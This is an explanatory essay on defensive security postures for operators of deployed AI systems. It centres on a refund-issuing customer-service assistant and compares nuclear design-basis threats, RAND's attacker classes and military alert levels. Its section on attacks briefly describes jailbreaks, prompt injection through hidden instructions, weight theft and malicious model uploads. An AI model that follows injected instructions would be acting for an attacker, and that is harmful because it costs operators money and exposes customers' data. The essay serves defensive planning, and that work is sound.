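# Standing security postures for deployed AI systems facing adversaries of unknown capability

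## What a standing security posture is and what operators do not know about attackers

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to answer questions from the public, handle complaints and carry out small transactions. The organisation that runs such a system for users is its operator, whether or not it built the underlying model. Some people will try to misuse the system, and the operator has to choose its defences before it knows who they are or how capable they are. A standing security posture is the defences that the operator keeps in force at all times.

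The word "posture" comes from general computer security, where it has a wider meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, defines *security posture* in its glossary to include an organisation's people, hardware, software and policies, along with its capability "to react as the situation changes". A standing posture is the part of this that is already in place when nothing seems wrong. Suppose an operator learns that a trick for fooling its chatbot is circulating on a forum, and blocks the trick the same day. The block is a response to a particular warning. The engineer on call, the switch that turns the chatbot off and the logs that show whether anyone used the trick earlier all had to exist beforehand, so they belong to the standing posture. The standing posture also includes whatever limited the damage before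 the operator heard of the trick.

### An assistant that can issue refunds

A mid-sized online retailer might use an AI assistant to handle its customer-service email. The assistant reads each message, looks up the customer's record, sends a reply and issues a refund if one seems warranted, all without an employee reading the exchange first. The assistant is an agent because it can act through tools, such as the refund system, as well as write text. The retailer did not train the underlying model, but pays a developer for access to it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

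This arrangement splits the defences between two companies. The developer controls the model's training, including how it learns to refuse certain requests. It also controls its own filters on traffic to the model and the security of the servers that hold the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The retailer controls the instructions it gives the model, the records the assistant can open, the size of a refund and the account it goes to, which cases need a person's approval, and how many messages one sender can submit in an hour. Both companies can have guardrails (rules, trained behaviours and filters meant to stop a model from accepting or producing forbidden content), since the retailer can add its own filters. If the retailer finds a weakness in the model, it cannot retrain the model, but it can report the weakness, build around it or change supplier.

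An operator that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers takes on more of the security work. *AI Threats*, a chapter of the No Starch Press handbook *Practical AI Security*, includes one system diagram for operators with only API access and another for operators that control both training and production. The second diagram has many more ways in, including engineers' notebooks, third-party code libraries and administrators' login keys. Both diagrams place the public outside the boundary of trust, so every email in the retailer's inbox counts as untrusted text.

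### The attacks that matter

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from the US government's Sandia laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) stress that jailbreaks are especially dangerous in agents, because a jailbroken agent can take actions as well as produce text.

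In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in material that a model reads make it act for the attacker. The user may be innocent. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak data through the documents the model consulted. No Starch Press notes that OWASP, a software-security body, puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for generative AI. No filter has fully stopped it, because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text.

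An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights from a server, or by asking it enough questions to build an imitation from the answers. This is mainly the developer's concern, unless the operator hosts the model.

Tampering means corrupting the data a model learns from or the components the system uses. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository, whose files could run an attacker's code on the machine that loaded them. Smith and Ingram report that models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing there a year later.

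But according to the same review, the model is one component in a larger system, and an attacker who already has a way into that system will often find the ordinary software around the model easier to attack than the model itself. A retailer could pay for the most jailbreak-resistant model on the market and still lose its customer database through an unpatched server.

What might someone want from the refund assistant in particular?

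- Money, through refunds for goods that never existed or that the retailer has already refunded.
- Customer records, to sell or to use in fraud.
- The retailer's good name as a sender. A fraudulent message is far more convincing when it really does come from the company's address.
- An embarrassing reply to post online.
- Disruption, by flooding the inbox until genuine customers wait for days, or by running up the retailer's bill for the model.
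- Knowledge of how the assistant decides, for use in a later attempt at any of the above.

Different kinds of attackers have these aims. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026), written for energy companies, associates criminal gangs with financial gain, hacktivists with activism and retaliation, attention-seekers with notoriety, and insiders with revenge or profit. It associates state-sponsored groups mainly with espionage and disruption. The retailer would want to add the ordinary customer who discovers that certain wording reliably produces a refund and tells friends.

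### Intent, opportunity and capability

Security analysts usually divide a threat into parts. In *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, Lee (2015) divides it into intent, the attacker's desire to target the organisation; capability, the means to do it; and opportunity, the opening the attacker needs, such as a software flaw or a careless employee. Lee does not consider an actor who lacks any one of these a current threat. A columnist in SecurityWeek took the same three parts from military rules of engagement, which forbade engaging anyone who had not displayed all three, and added that a business on the internet has no safe zone from which to assess an adversary. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) uses capability, intent and targeting to estimate how likely an attack is, and deals with the defender's weaknesses separately.

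Under Lee's version, anyone with an email account has the opportunity to attack the retailer, which can narrow that opportunity but cannot remove it without shutting the inbox. The retailer can safely assume intent, because the assistant hands out money. The remaining element, capability, would determine how strong the defences have to be, but it is very hard for the retailer to observe.

One reason operators know little about attackers is that many attackers go to great lengths to hide their identity and avoid tracking, as the Department of Energy warns. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), a guide for financial firms that test themselves with simulated attacks, describes online identities that are spread across many places and not linked to a single physical location. An operator who doesn't know who is behind an attempt cannot look up what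 else that person has done.

The attempts themselves are poor evidence of an attacker's capability too. If a clumsy attack fails, the retailer learns what the sender tried, but not what the sender may have held back. If an attack succeeds, the attacker was not necessarily highly capable. The Bank of England complains that many organisations call an attack "advanced" simply because it got past their defences, when many such attacks are not especially advanced.

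Attackers also buy capabilities they lack, and an estimate of their own skill leaves these out. Criminal groups rent ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to customers with little technical knowledge. A No Starch Press chapter reports AI-assisted phishing and fake video on sale as a service for as little as $400 a month. The same chapter summarises a scale from the research institute RAND, whose lowest class of attacker is roughly one person with several days and up to $1,000 to spend, which could cover two months of the service. At the high end of the market, a Russian broker has publicly offered $20 million for a successful attack on iPhones and Android phones.

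Attackers can also become more capable without spending money or practising. When a more capable AI tool is released, everyone with access to it benefits at once, so a fraudster who could not write working attack code in the spring may be able to by summer without learning any new skills.

Lee is more hopeful. He writes that capabilities "tend to be easier to identify" because many are public and attackers repeatedly use the effective ones, and he gives phishing emails as an example. He is right about methods already in circulation, and an operator has no excuse for ignoring those. But a catalogue of known methods shows only the least that the operator should expect. To say that its defences are enough, the operator would also need to know the most that attackers could do.

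Even a well-observed attacker may not fit a single rating. In Cyber Prep, a method from the US non-profit MITRE, an organisation sets its defences according to the level of adversary it expects, judged on capability, intent and targeting. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Cyber Prep's designers Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, concedes that many adversaries show a mixture of levels and that organisations differ in how they account for them. For example, a brilliant but bored student might rate high on capability but low on intent and targeting.

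### Attackers who adapt

An attacker's capability is hidden from the operator, and it can also change in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method to beat it. NIST calls the general pattern "threat shifting" and describes four forms, all of which the retailer could face. The attacker can wait, sending harmless emails for a month to see how the assistant behaves. The attacker can pick another target, perhaps a competitor with a weaker assistant, which helps only the retailer. The attacker can add resources, such as using a thousand email accounts instead of one. Or the attacker can change the method, hiding instructions in an attached invoice once the filter can catch them in the body of the message.

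An attacker's effort depends partly on what a successful attack would yield. No Starch Press recounts a 2024 case in which criminals cheated a mining company out of millions of dollars by taking over its chief executive's email. The fraud had begun almost a year earlier, when the executive travelled abroad and stayed in a hotel that the criminals had set up for the purpose, with a lobby, room service and compromised Wi-Fi. A $40 refund from a retailer would not justify that much effort, but the retailer's whole customer database might. The retailer therefore has some influence over its attackers' effort, because it decides how much one successful attack can yield.

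A defence that works only while attackers do not understand it will not work for long if they study it. Cryptographers had reached this conclusion by 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires that a system not depend on secrecy and cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Designers have to treat their method as public while creating it, but they do not have to publish it, as Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out.

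The case for assuming this is, if anything, stronger for the refund assistant than for a field cipher. An attacker can write to the assistant as often as the retailer allows, learn from each reply, and may be able to rent the same model from the same developer and practise in private. The retailer's defences differ a good deal in how well they meet Kerckhoffs's test. A filter that looks for suspicious wording does poorly, because it depends largely on attackers not knowing which wordings it misses, and it has no key that the retailer can change when someone finds out. Secrecy can still delay attackers, but the retailer should not count on it. A $50 cap on refunds, enforced by ordinary code in the payment system, does better because an attacker who knows about it still cannot get $51 in one refund. Knowing about the cap does invite many requests for $49, so the retailer also needs a limit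 on the total.

### Four views of what should carry the weight

Operators and their advisers respond to this uncertainty in four main ways. The first is to specify the attacker that the system must be able to defeat, and to build until it can. The second is to keep a moderate level of protection in ordinary times and raise it when the threat rises. The third is to assume that some attack will succeed and limit the damage it can do. The fourth is to search constantly for weaknesses and fix each one quickly.

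Most operators combine them. The retailer might set its filters with a professional fraudster in mind, send all refunds to human staff during a wave of fraud, cap refunds all year round and pay outsiders to attack the assistant every month. The disagreement is over which of these to rely on when the others fail, and in practice it affects how operators spend money and staff time. An engineer who spends a month improving a filter can't spend it separating the refund tool from the customer database. Raising and lowering defences requires someone to watch for warning signs, and usually a subscription to threat reports. Constant testing can produce enough findings to fill a small team's week before anyone asks whether the system should have so much access. Limits on damage are cheap to run once they exist, but a customer with a broken kettle has to wait for a person to approve the refund.

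## Choosing a specified attacker to defend against

Security planners who build to beat a specified attacker begin by writing that attacker down, with numbers where they can.

An online retailer's engineers can design to a goal like "Stop one professional fraudster who has 1,000 email accounts, $10,000 and three weeks", but not to "Make the refund assistant secure". The specific goal lets them see that a limit on refunds per email address will fail, and that the limit has to attach to something scarcer, such as a past order or a payment card. The finance department can compare the cost of that limit with the refunds such a fraudster could take. The retailer can also give a hired tester the same budget and learn from the result. Without an agreed budget, managers can dismiss a successful test attack as more trouble than a real fraudster would take, and critics can dismiss a failed one as too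 little.

US nuclear regulators have worked this way since the late 1970s, long enough for auditors to have examined how they choose the attacker.

### How the NRC specifies its attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, calls its specified attacker a design basis threat. It defines this as a general description of the adversaries that a plant must defend against "with high assurance". In the public version, several well-trained and dedicated people attack with hand-carried weapons, and someone inside the plant helps them. The NRC keeps the detailed version secret.

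The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC rewrote its description of the threat in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC gathers no intelligence of its own, so its threat assessment staff began by searching other agencies' intelligence reports for capabilities that terrorists had shown anywhere in the world. The NRC calls each of these capabilities, whether a weapon, a piece of equipment or a tactic, an adversary characteristic.

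The staff then screened the characteristics. They set aside any that the threat already included and any that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they asked what kind of group had used the capability, whether it had done so in a stable country or during a civil war, and how often the capability had appeared. They also asked whether attackers could buy it on the open or black market, and whether the target had been as well guarded as a nuclear plant. The Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels attacked in 2002, for example, had not been.

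The staff then consulted the Department of Energy, which guards similar sites, and in January 2003 they sent a draft to plant owners, other federal agencies, state governments and the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. They asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably face and what the new defences would cost. In April the commissioners who head the agency settled the final version by majority vote. Plants had until the end of October 2004 to put new security plans into effect.

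Much of this was judgement, because intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants was scarce. The staff set the number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because a bigger cell would be more likely to be detected before it could strike. They also assumed that several cells like those of September 11 would not all choose the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict these judgements, but they stressed how uncertain the size of any attack was. The NRC required plants to be ready for the resulting attack but did not present it as the worst possible.

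### What GAO found

To test this process, GAO's auditors interviewed the NRC's analysts and three of the four commissioners who had been in office in 2003. They compared the finished threat with the NRC's own threat papers and with the Energy Department's equivalent. They also visited four plants to see the new defences and watched three force-on-force inspections, which centre on mock armed assaults. They judged the process "generally logical and well defined", but criticised the points where questions of threat and cost had become mixed.

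To save time, the NRC had its threat analysts study intelligence and take the industry's comments during the same months. The industry objected to the size of the vehicle bomb in the draft because it thought such a large bomb was unlikely and some sites lacked the land to put barriers far enough out. The staff cut the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped several weapons the industry had objected to. NRC officials told GAO that further analysis explained these changes. GAO did not show otherwise, but it found that the process created an appearance of industry influence.

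The commissioners then removed two more weapons, although the staff had concluded that attackers could plausibly use both against a US plant. The staff had reported that one had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured training videos. The commission gave no reason in its summary of the changes. In written comments, one commissioner called the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use was becoming more likely, but wanted the staff to work out first whether a private force could reasonably face them. A commissioner who wanted both weapons in the threat told GAO that he supported including one of them because the defence against it was affordable. Commissioners on both sides evidently considered cost, but nobody had written down how much weight it should have.

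GAO asked the NRC to set explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably be expected to face. NRC officials said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, which was GAO's aim.

The phrase "enemy of the United States" comes from a 1967 rule that NRC officials traced to a fear that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. Under the rule, plants do not have to defend against such an enemy, whether a foreign government or some other person. The NRC did not use the rule in 2003 to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda. But it had no test for which weapons marked an attacker as an enemy, so the industry could argue that weapons that were expensive to defend against did.

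GAO later recorded two changes. The NRC moved the first review of industry comments to another office, so that the threat analysts could finish an initial assessment before hearing from the industry. A 2007 rule also clarified that the exclusion was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. GAO counted its request for criteria as met. The clarification addresses attacks that need an army, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the cost of stopping a weapon that terrorists can also buy.

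### RAND's five attackers and five levels

The NRC specifies an attacker for a single industry that it regulates. AI developers have no such regulator, and until recently they had no common way to describe an attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) argued that companies left to define their own security needs can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough. That may be acceptable when only the company's own money is at risk, but RAND considered it a problem when a theft could harm everyone else.

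RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The classes describe operations, so one group can run operations in several classes. A capable gang that sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, even if it could mount an OC3 operation against a target it cared about.

| Class of attack | People | Time and budget | What they start with | The matching security level |
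|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited professional skill | Several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 can likely stop these attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million (for the syndicate) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 can likely stop them |
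| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's legal cover | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most of them |

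The wording in the last column gets weaker towards the bottom. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

To decide what belonged in each security level, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then put each measure against a method into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that means to stop criminals but not states can skip defenses against those eight. Specifying an attacker is useful largely because it helps a company decide what not to buy, since a company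 that tries to be safe from everyone has no basis for declining any purchase.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's scale is therefore least reliable for the attackers who could do the most harm. The researchers also expected that they had underestimated the top classes, because the public never hears of most state operations.

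An operator such as the retailer has to apply this scale with care. The feasibility scores refer to the chance that a single operation succeeds, and a public inbox receives many attempts. If 100 independent attempts each had a 1% chance, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. More fundamentally, RAND's levels are about the theft of weights. RAND excluded misuse of a model through its ordinary interface, as well as prompt injection unless the injected text makes a computer run code. A developer could reach SL3 and still sell the retailer a model that any customer can persuade to issue an unwarranted refund. The attacker classes suit the refund assistant well enough, but the retailer has to work out the matching defences itself.

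### Defences that take years to build

An attacker may not need to steal a model's weights if the ideas behind them are easier to steal. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extend RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that improve models. They keep the five attacker classes and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They held a workshop with twenty experts and catalogued 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to know-how. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but know-how is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal it.

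Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. By ISL5, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site and accept limits on travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what protection a company would need to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker, but they do not tell any company which level to choose.

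The experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and loose talk by former employees. All of these depend mostly on the defender's own mistakes. This finding weakens the case for specifying an attacker, because the choice of attacker makes little difference to weaknesses the company has to fix anyway.

The case for specifying the attacker early is much stronger when the defence is a building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, sets out requirements for stopping the OC5 attacker. Its authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. It also wants them to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the parts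 that are slow to build already exist.

The draft therefore concentrates on the defences that take longest to build. Weights would sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, in buildings constructed to a version of the US standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that a thief who had beaten every other defence still could not steal the weights. Chips would have to protect a model even from the computer they are plugged into. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a developer that misses the design stage cannot influence it later. An operator can rewrite a filter in an afternoon when the threat changes, but a developer has to start work on an SL5 building before a state takes an interest.

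Nobody has yet shown that the design would work. Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also call the detection of hostile content in incoming data an open research problem, and judge the best available measures insufficient against sophisticated attackers. This problem affects ordinary operators too, because the refund assistant has to read untrusted text to do its job. The standard requires isolation and human review of outside data before it enters the protected network, but a retailer with thousands of emails a day can't do the same.

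Existing rules for data centres do not fill the gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate computing may be infeasible at the data rates AI requires.

### Which attackers AI developers plan for

The leading developers publish frameworks that tie safeguards to how dangerous their models have become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some developers commit to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders (RAND's OC3), while others have made no public security commitments.

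Anthropic has been the most explicit about who is out of scope. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in May 2025 the company amended a footnote on the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's notes on the change, the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. But RAND's OC3 includes insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so a standard with this exclusion may cover less of that class than a reader would assume.

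Anthropic replaced much of that structure in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had expected that, at some later levels, it probably could not achieve high robustness against misuse by state-level actors on its own, and had hoped governments would help by then. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies the company's main justification for the rewrite as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down to add safeguards may fall behind others that don't. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is built around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review. An appendix contains its notes on the old safety levels.

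The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Readers can look up the attacker that goes with each level, but these are recommendations, which are weaker than promises.

OpenAI starts from the model's capabilities, which its Preparedness Framework rates, with "High" and "Critical" as the upper ratings in cybersecurity. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, complained that an earlier version committed the company to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism more likely. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, after a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after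 the Hugging Face breach*. New monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged its safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

These approaches are hard to compare because some rate the model and others describe the attacker. A "Critical" rating indicates how much harm a stolen or misused model could do, but not whether the company could keep the model from ten professional criminals, let alone a state.

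### Fuller tools for vetted users

A developer can also specify the people it trusts and treat everyone else as a possible attacker. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released it only to selected members of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, with all approved members to follow within weeks. The previous model in the series, rated High, went to every Daybreak Red customer the same day.

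OpenAI may have chosen not to withhold the model entirely because it helps defenders find flaws to repair. OpenAI reports that its researchers used the model to find 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity and has begun to fix. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Criminals could use the same information to break into systems.

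With vetting, the developer doesn't have to guess how capable every stranger is, but must trust each customer's security as well as its honesty. A criminal who would never pass the vetting may be able to steal the login of a firm that did, and the RAND workshop rated exposed passwords as within an amateur's reach. An OC5 attacker could set up a plausible security firm and apply. Vetting therefore makes it harder to avoid specifying an attacker, since somebody still has to decide what kind of thief an approved customer must be able to keep out.

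The retailer can use the same idea at much lower stakes. Customers with a long purchase history and a verified payment card might get larger refunds without human approval, while new customers get only small ones. Old accounts would then become worth stealing, and the retailer would have to protect them better.

### Whether the specified attacker drifts towards the affordable one

The most serious complaint about specifying an attacker is that the people who write the description will, over time, come to describe one they can afford to stop, because they usually know what the defences will cost.

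The NRC's experience supports much of this. Its staff cut the size of the bomb in the specified threat to the industry's figure. One weapon that the commissioners removed had been standard in terrorist arsenals since the 1970s, according to the NRC's own analysis. The staff had kept it over the industry's objection. The Energy Department, which guarded comparable sites against similar sabotage, included weapons that the NRC left out. Anthropic's 2025 footnote also narrowed the set of attackers, though the company's notes on it do not mention cost.

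But cost only partly shaped the description of the attacker in 2003. The industry estimated that defending against a violent insider would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff, and said it could find no cost-effective solution. The NRC's staff kept the insider in the threat anyway, though the commissioners softened the requirement by accepting background checks, substance testing and psychological evaluation as ways to make such an insider less likely. The new threat was also tougher than the old one in nearly every respect, and the industry estimated that plants had spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 2001.

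Defenders of the method reasonably reply that every operator has a limited budget, so an operator with no written attacker also leaves some attackers unopposed, without knowing which. A written description of the attacker at least shows where the operator's protection stops and who must defend against anything beyond it. The NRC could point to other government bodies for this. Its commissioners assigned airborne attacks primarily to the federal government, worked with the aviation authorities on them, and told their staff to keep coordinating with other agencies in case an attack exceeded the specified threat. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed security outside the plants' fences and had finished 14 such reviews by the end of 2005.

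This reply depends on two conditions that AI operators often can't meet. The first is that someone other than its author can read the line. The NRC's detailed threat description was secret, but GAO's auditors could see it and Congress could act on what they found. Congress ordered the NRC in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 to consider 12 factors, including large coordinated teams and attacks from the air. No comparable auditor can inspect a retailer's private notes on which fraudsters it has decided not to defend against.

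If a framework excludes some attackers, another body has to accept responsibility for defending against them. Anthropic hoped that governments would help with state-level attackers, and the SL5 Task Force is still asking whether government must take part in vetting. Excluding state-level attackers from a framework is honest, but it leaves no one defending against them until some agency agrees to do so.

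In 2003, one NRC commissioner proposed a better way to handle the cost problem. He wanted to keep the larger vehicle bomb in the specified threat and exempt sites without enough land for the barriers, requiring those sites to withstand only the smaller bomb. The official estimate of the danger would still have matched the evidence, and each exemption would have recorded a known shortfall at a named site. The majority voted instead to use the smaller bomb as the standard for every site.

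The retailer can list the attackers it considers plausible, including an organised fraud gang and a bribed employee, before anyone discusses the budget. It can then mark the ones its own defences should stop, perhaps only the lone professional, and name who will deal with each of the others, such as the model's developer, the payment company or an insurer. If no one is named for one of those others, the retailer bears that risk itself.

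## Raising and lowering defences with the threat, and varying them at random

Full protection against even one specified attacker costs money every day, including the many days without an attack. Suppose the retailer's assistant issues 200 refunds a day and an employee needs five minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all takes nearly 17 hours of work a day, or about 6,000 hours a year. If fraudsters attack in waves totalling 20 days a year, checking every refund only on those days takes about 330 hours.

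An operator that raises and lowers its defences with the threat tries to save that difference. It writes down beforehand which measures it will add to a modest baseline, who may add them and when they end. People under attack have little time to design new controls, and rushed controls can break the service. To raise its defences, the operator only has to notice that the danger has grown, which takes less information than specifying an attacker. But it still has to choose the baseline without knowing how capable its attackers are.

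### Five alert levels at military bases

The US military has protected its bases this way for decades. It uses five force protection conditions (FPCONs), and bases post the current one prominently at the gate (Brimage-Gray, *FPCON 101*, 2024). The Department of Defense's *DoD Antiterrorism (AT) Standards* (2006) publicly lists the measures for each condition.

| Level | When it applies | Examples of what it adds | How long a base can sustain it |
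|---|---|---|---|
| NORMAL | A general global threat of terrorism | Entry control, random spot checks of vehicles and visitors | As routine |
| ALPHA | A higher general threat, of unpredictable nature and extent | More spot checks, regular briefings for staff and families | Indefinitely, by requirement |
| BRAVO | An increased or more predictable threat | Mail screening, identity checks on visitors, no parking near important buildings | Long use may affect operations and relations with local authorities |
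| CHARLIE | An incident, or intelligence that an attack or targeting is likely | Recall of extra staff, fewer open gates, essential flights only | Long use may cause hardship |
| DELTA | An attack in the immediate area, or intelligence that one is imminent against a specific place or person | Searches of almost every vehicle and every bag, closed schools, no non-essential movement | Not for an extended period |

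Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it. The list for land bases grows from four measures at NORMAL to 62 at DELTA, and some of the added measures prepare the base for the next level. At ALPHA, for example, staff test the mass warning system, review their plans for barriers and work out what resources they would need for BRAVO.

No formula turns intelligence into a security level. *App J THREATCON*, older guidance from when the military called the levels THREATCONs, warned of "no direct correlation" between intelligence and the level, and left the choice to the commander's judgement. *Security officials caution employees to be aware of force protection conditions* (Pitts, 2020) reports that installations tightened security in January 2020 because of heightened activity in the Middle East. A commander can respond to news like that without knowing who might attack the base or how.

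The commander for each region sets the minimum level for all the bases there. Subordinate commanders can go above it on their own, but need their superior's written agreement to go below it. This lets the person closest to the danger act quickly. It also makes levels easier to raise than to lower, so the Department of Defense requires a review process that brings the level down as soon as conditions allow. The department says long periods at a high level can harm security as well as the base's other work. It advises commanders to consider adding a few local measures to a lower level instead of moving to a higher one.

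DELTA is the clearest case. A base that has closed its schools, grounded most of its aircraft and stopped non-essential movement does little except protect itself, and the guards who search the vehicles need rest. The department describes DELTA as usually local and sets no time limit, but in practice commanders seldom hold it for more than a few days.

The list is now 20 years old, and the department keeps its current measures in a separate volume. Under *DoD Antiterrorism Program Support to Force Protection* (2025), the system is still "threat-driven". The Defense Intelligence Agency rates the threat in every country, and commanders decide how to respond. Regional commanders may modify a mandatory measure if it conflicts with another of the military's alert systems.

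### From warnings to schedules on military networks

One of those other systems covers computer networks, and the military at first copied it almost exactly from its system for bases. Nextgov's *Cyberattacks spur new warning system* (1998) describes an early version with levels up to Delta. As the threat rose, officials would take stricter steps, such as disconnecting from the internet and monitoring every system in real time.

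A year later the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations Condition* (1999) extended the idea to the whole department under the name INFOCON. Its levels were ALPHA for an increased risk of attack, BRAVO for a specific risk, CHARLIE for a limited attack and DELTA for a general attack. The top two levels applied only once an attack had begun, whereas a base commander can declare CHARLIE, or even DELTA, on intelligence alone.

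The Joint Chiefs of Staff knew they could not rely heavily on warnings. They expected little time to react during an attack and told commanders not to wait until they knew who the attacker was, since they would usually find out afterwards, if ever. They admitted that it might be hard to tell an attack from a fault or an operator's mistake, and advised staff to assume malice until they knew otherwise. The right response also depended on the wider situation, so an intruder who did no damage might justify NORMAL or ALPHA in peacetime but CHARLIE in a crisis. A commander who overreacted could help the attacker by cutting off the department's own communications.

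In January 2006, U.S. Strategic Command's *Department of Defense (DoD) Information Operations Condition (INFOCON) System Procedures* (2006) replaced what it called a "threat-based" reactive system with a "readiness-based" proactive one. The new system was based on the assumption that a determined intruder will always get into a networked system. Commanders could not count on being warned of an intrusion, or even on noticing it, so they were to have administrators search for and remove intruders on a schedule.

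Administrators keep a record of each machine in a known good state, including its user accounts, programs and settings. At regular intervals they compare the machine with the record, investigate any unauthorised change, and restore the machine to its known good state. The interval is 180 days at INFOCON 5, the lowest level of readiness, then 90, 60, 30 and finally 15 days at INFOCON 1. If an intruder arrives at a random moment and the next restoration removes every trace, the intruder has on average half an interval to work in, which is 90 days at INFOCON 5 and about a week at INFOCON 1. But an intruder can come straight back if the restored machine has the same flaw, so administrators have to keep the known good copy patched.

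Commanders were now to raise the level mainly because of their own plans. Before a major operation, for example, they would raise it early enough for administrators to finish at least one full cycle. U.S. Strategic Command put most of the burden on administrators, wanted users to notice as little as possible, and excluded measures that would amount to a "self-imposed denial of service". Commanders could separately order narrow blocks on traffic if a specific threat called for them. Threats could still justify a higher level, and commanders could use one cycle at INFOCON 4 to clean up after a worldwide computer worm.

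Four years after the change, an airman at a base in Germany was still giving his colleagues the older explanation, that the INFOCON level changed when threat levels did (Cartagena, 2010, *INFOCON aids in protecting vital info*).

INFOCON's successor, the Cyberspace Protection Conditions (CPCON), seems to have partly returned to raising defences with the threat. In training material for 2026, the Department of Defense ties each of the five levels to a degree of risk and to the functions that staff should protect first during a significant event. At CPCON 5 and CPCON 4 they protect all functions, but at CPCON 1, when the risk is very high, they concentrate on critical ones. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025) likewise treats CPCON 5 as the least restrictive level, with all network functions permitted. Users may lose some services at more restrictive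 levels, a disruption that the 2006 system tried to avoid. The full instruction behind CPCON may well keep the scheduled restorations too, since an operator can restore systems on a schedule to remove undetected intrusions and still shed less important functions during an attack it has detected.

### A ladder for the refund assistant

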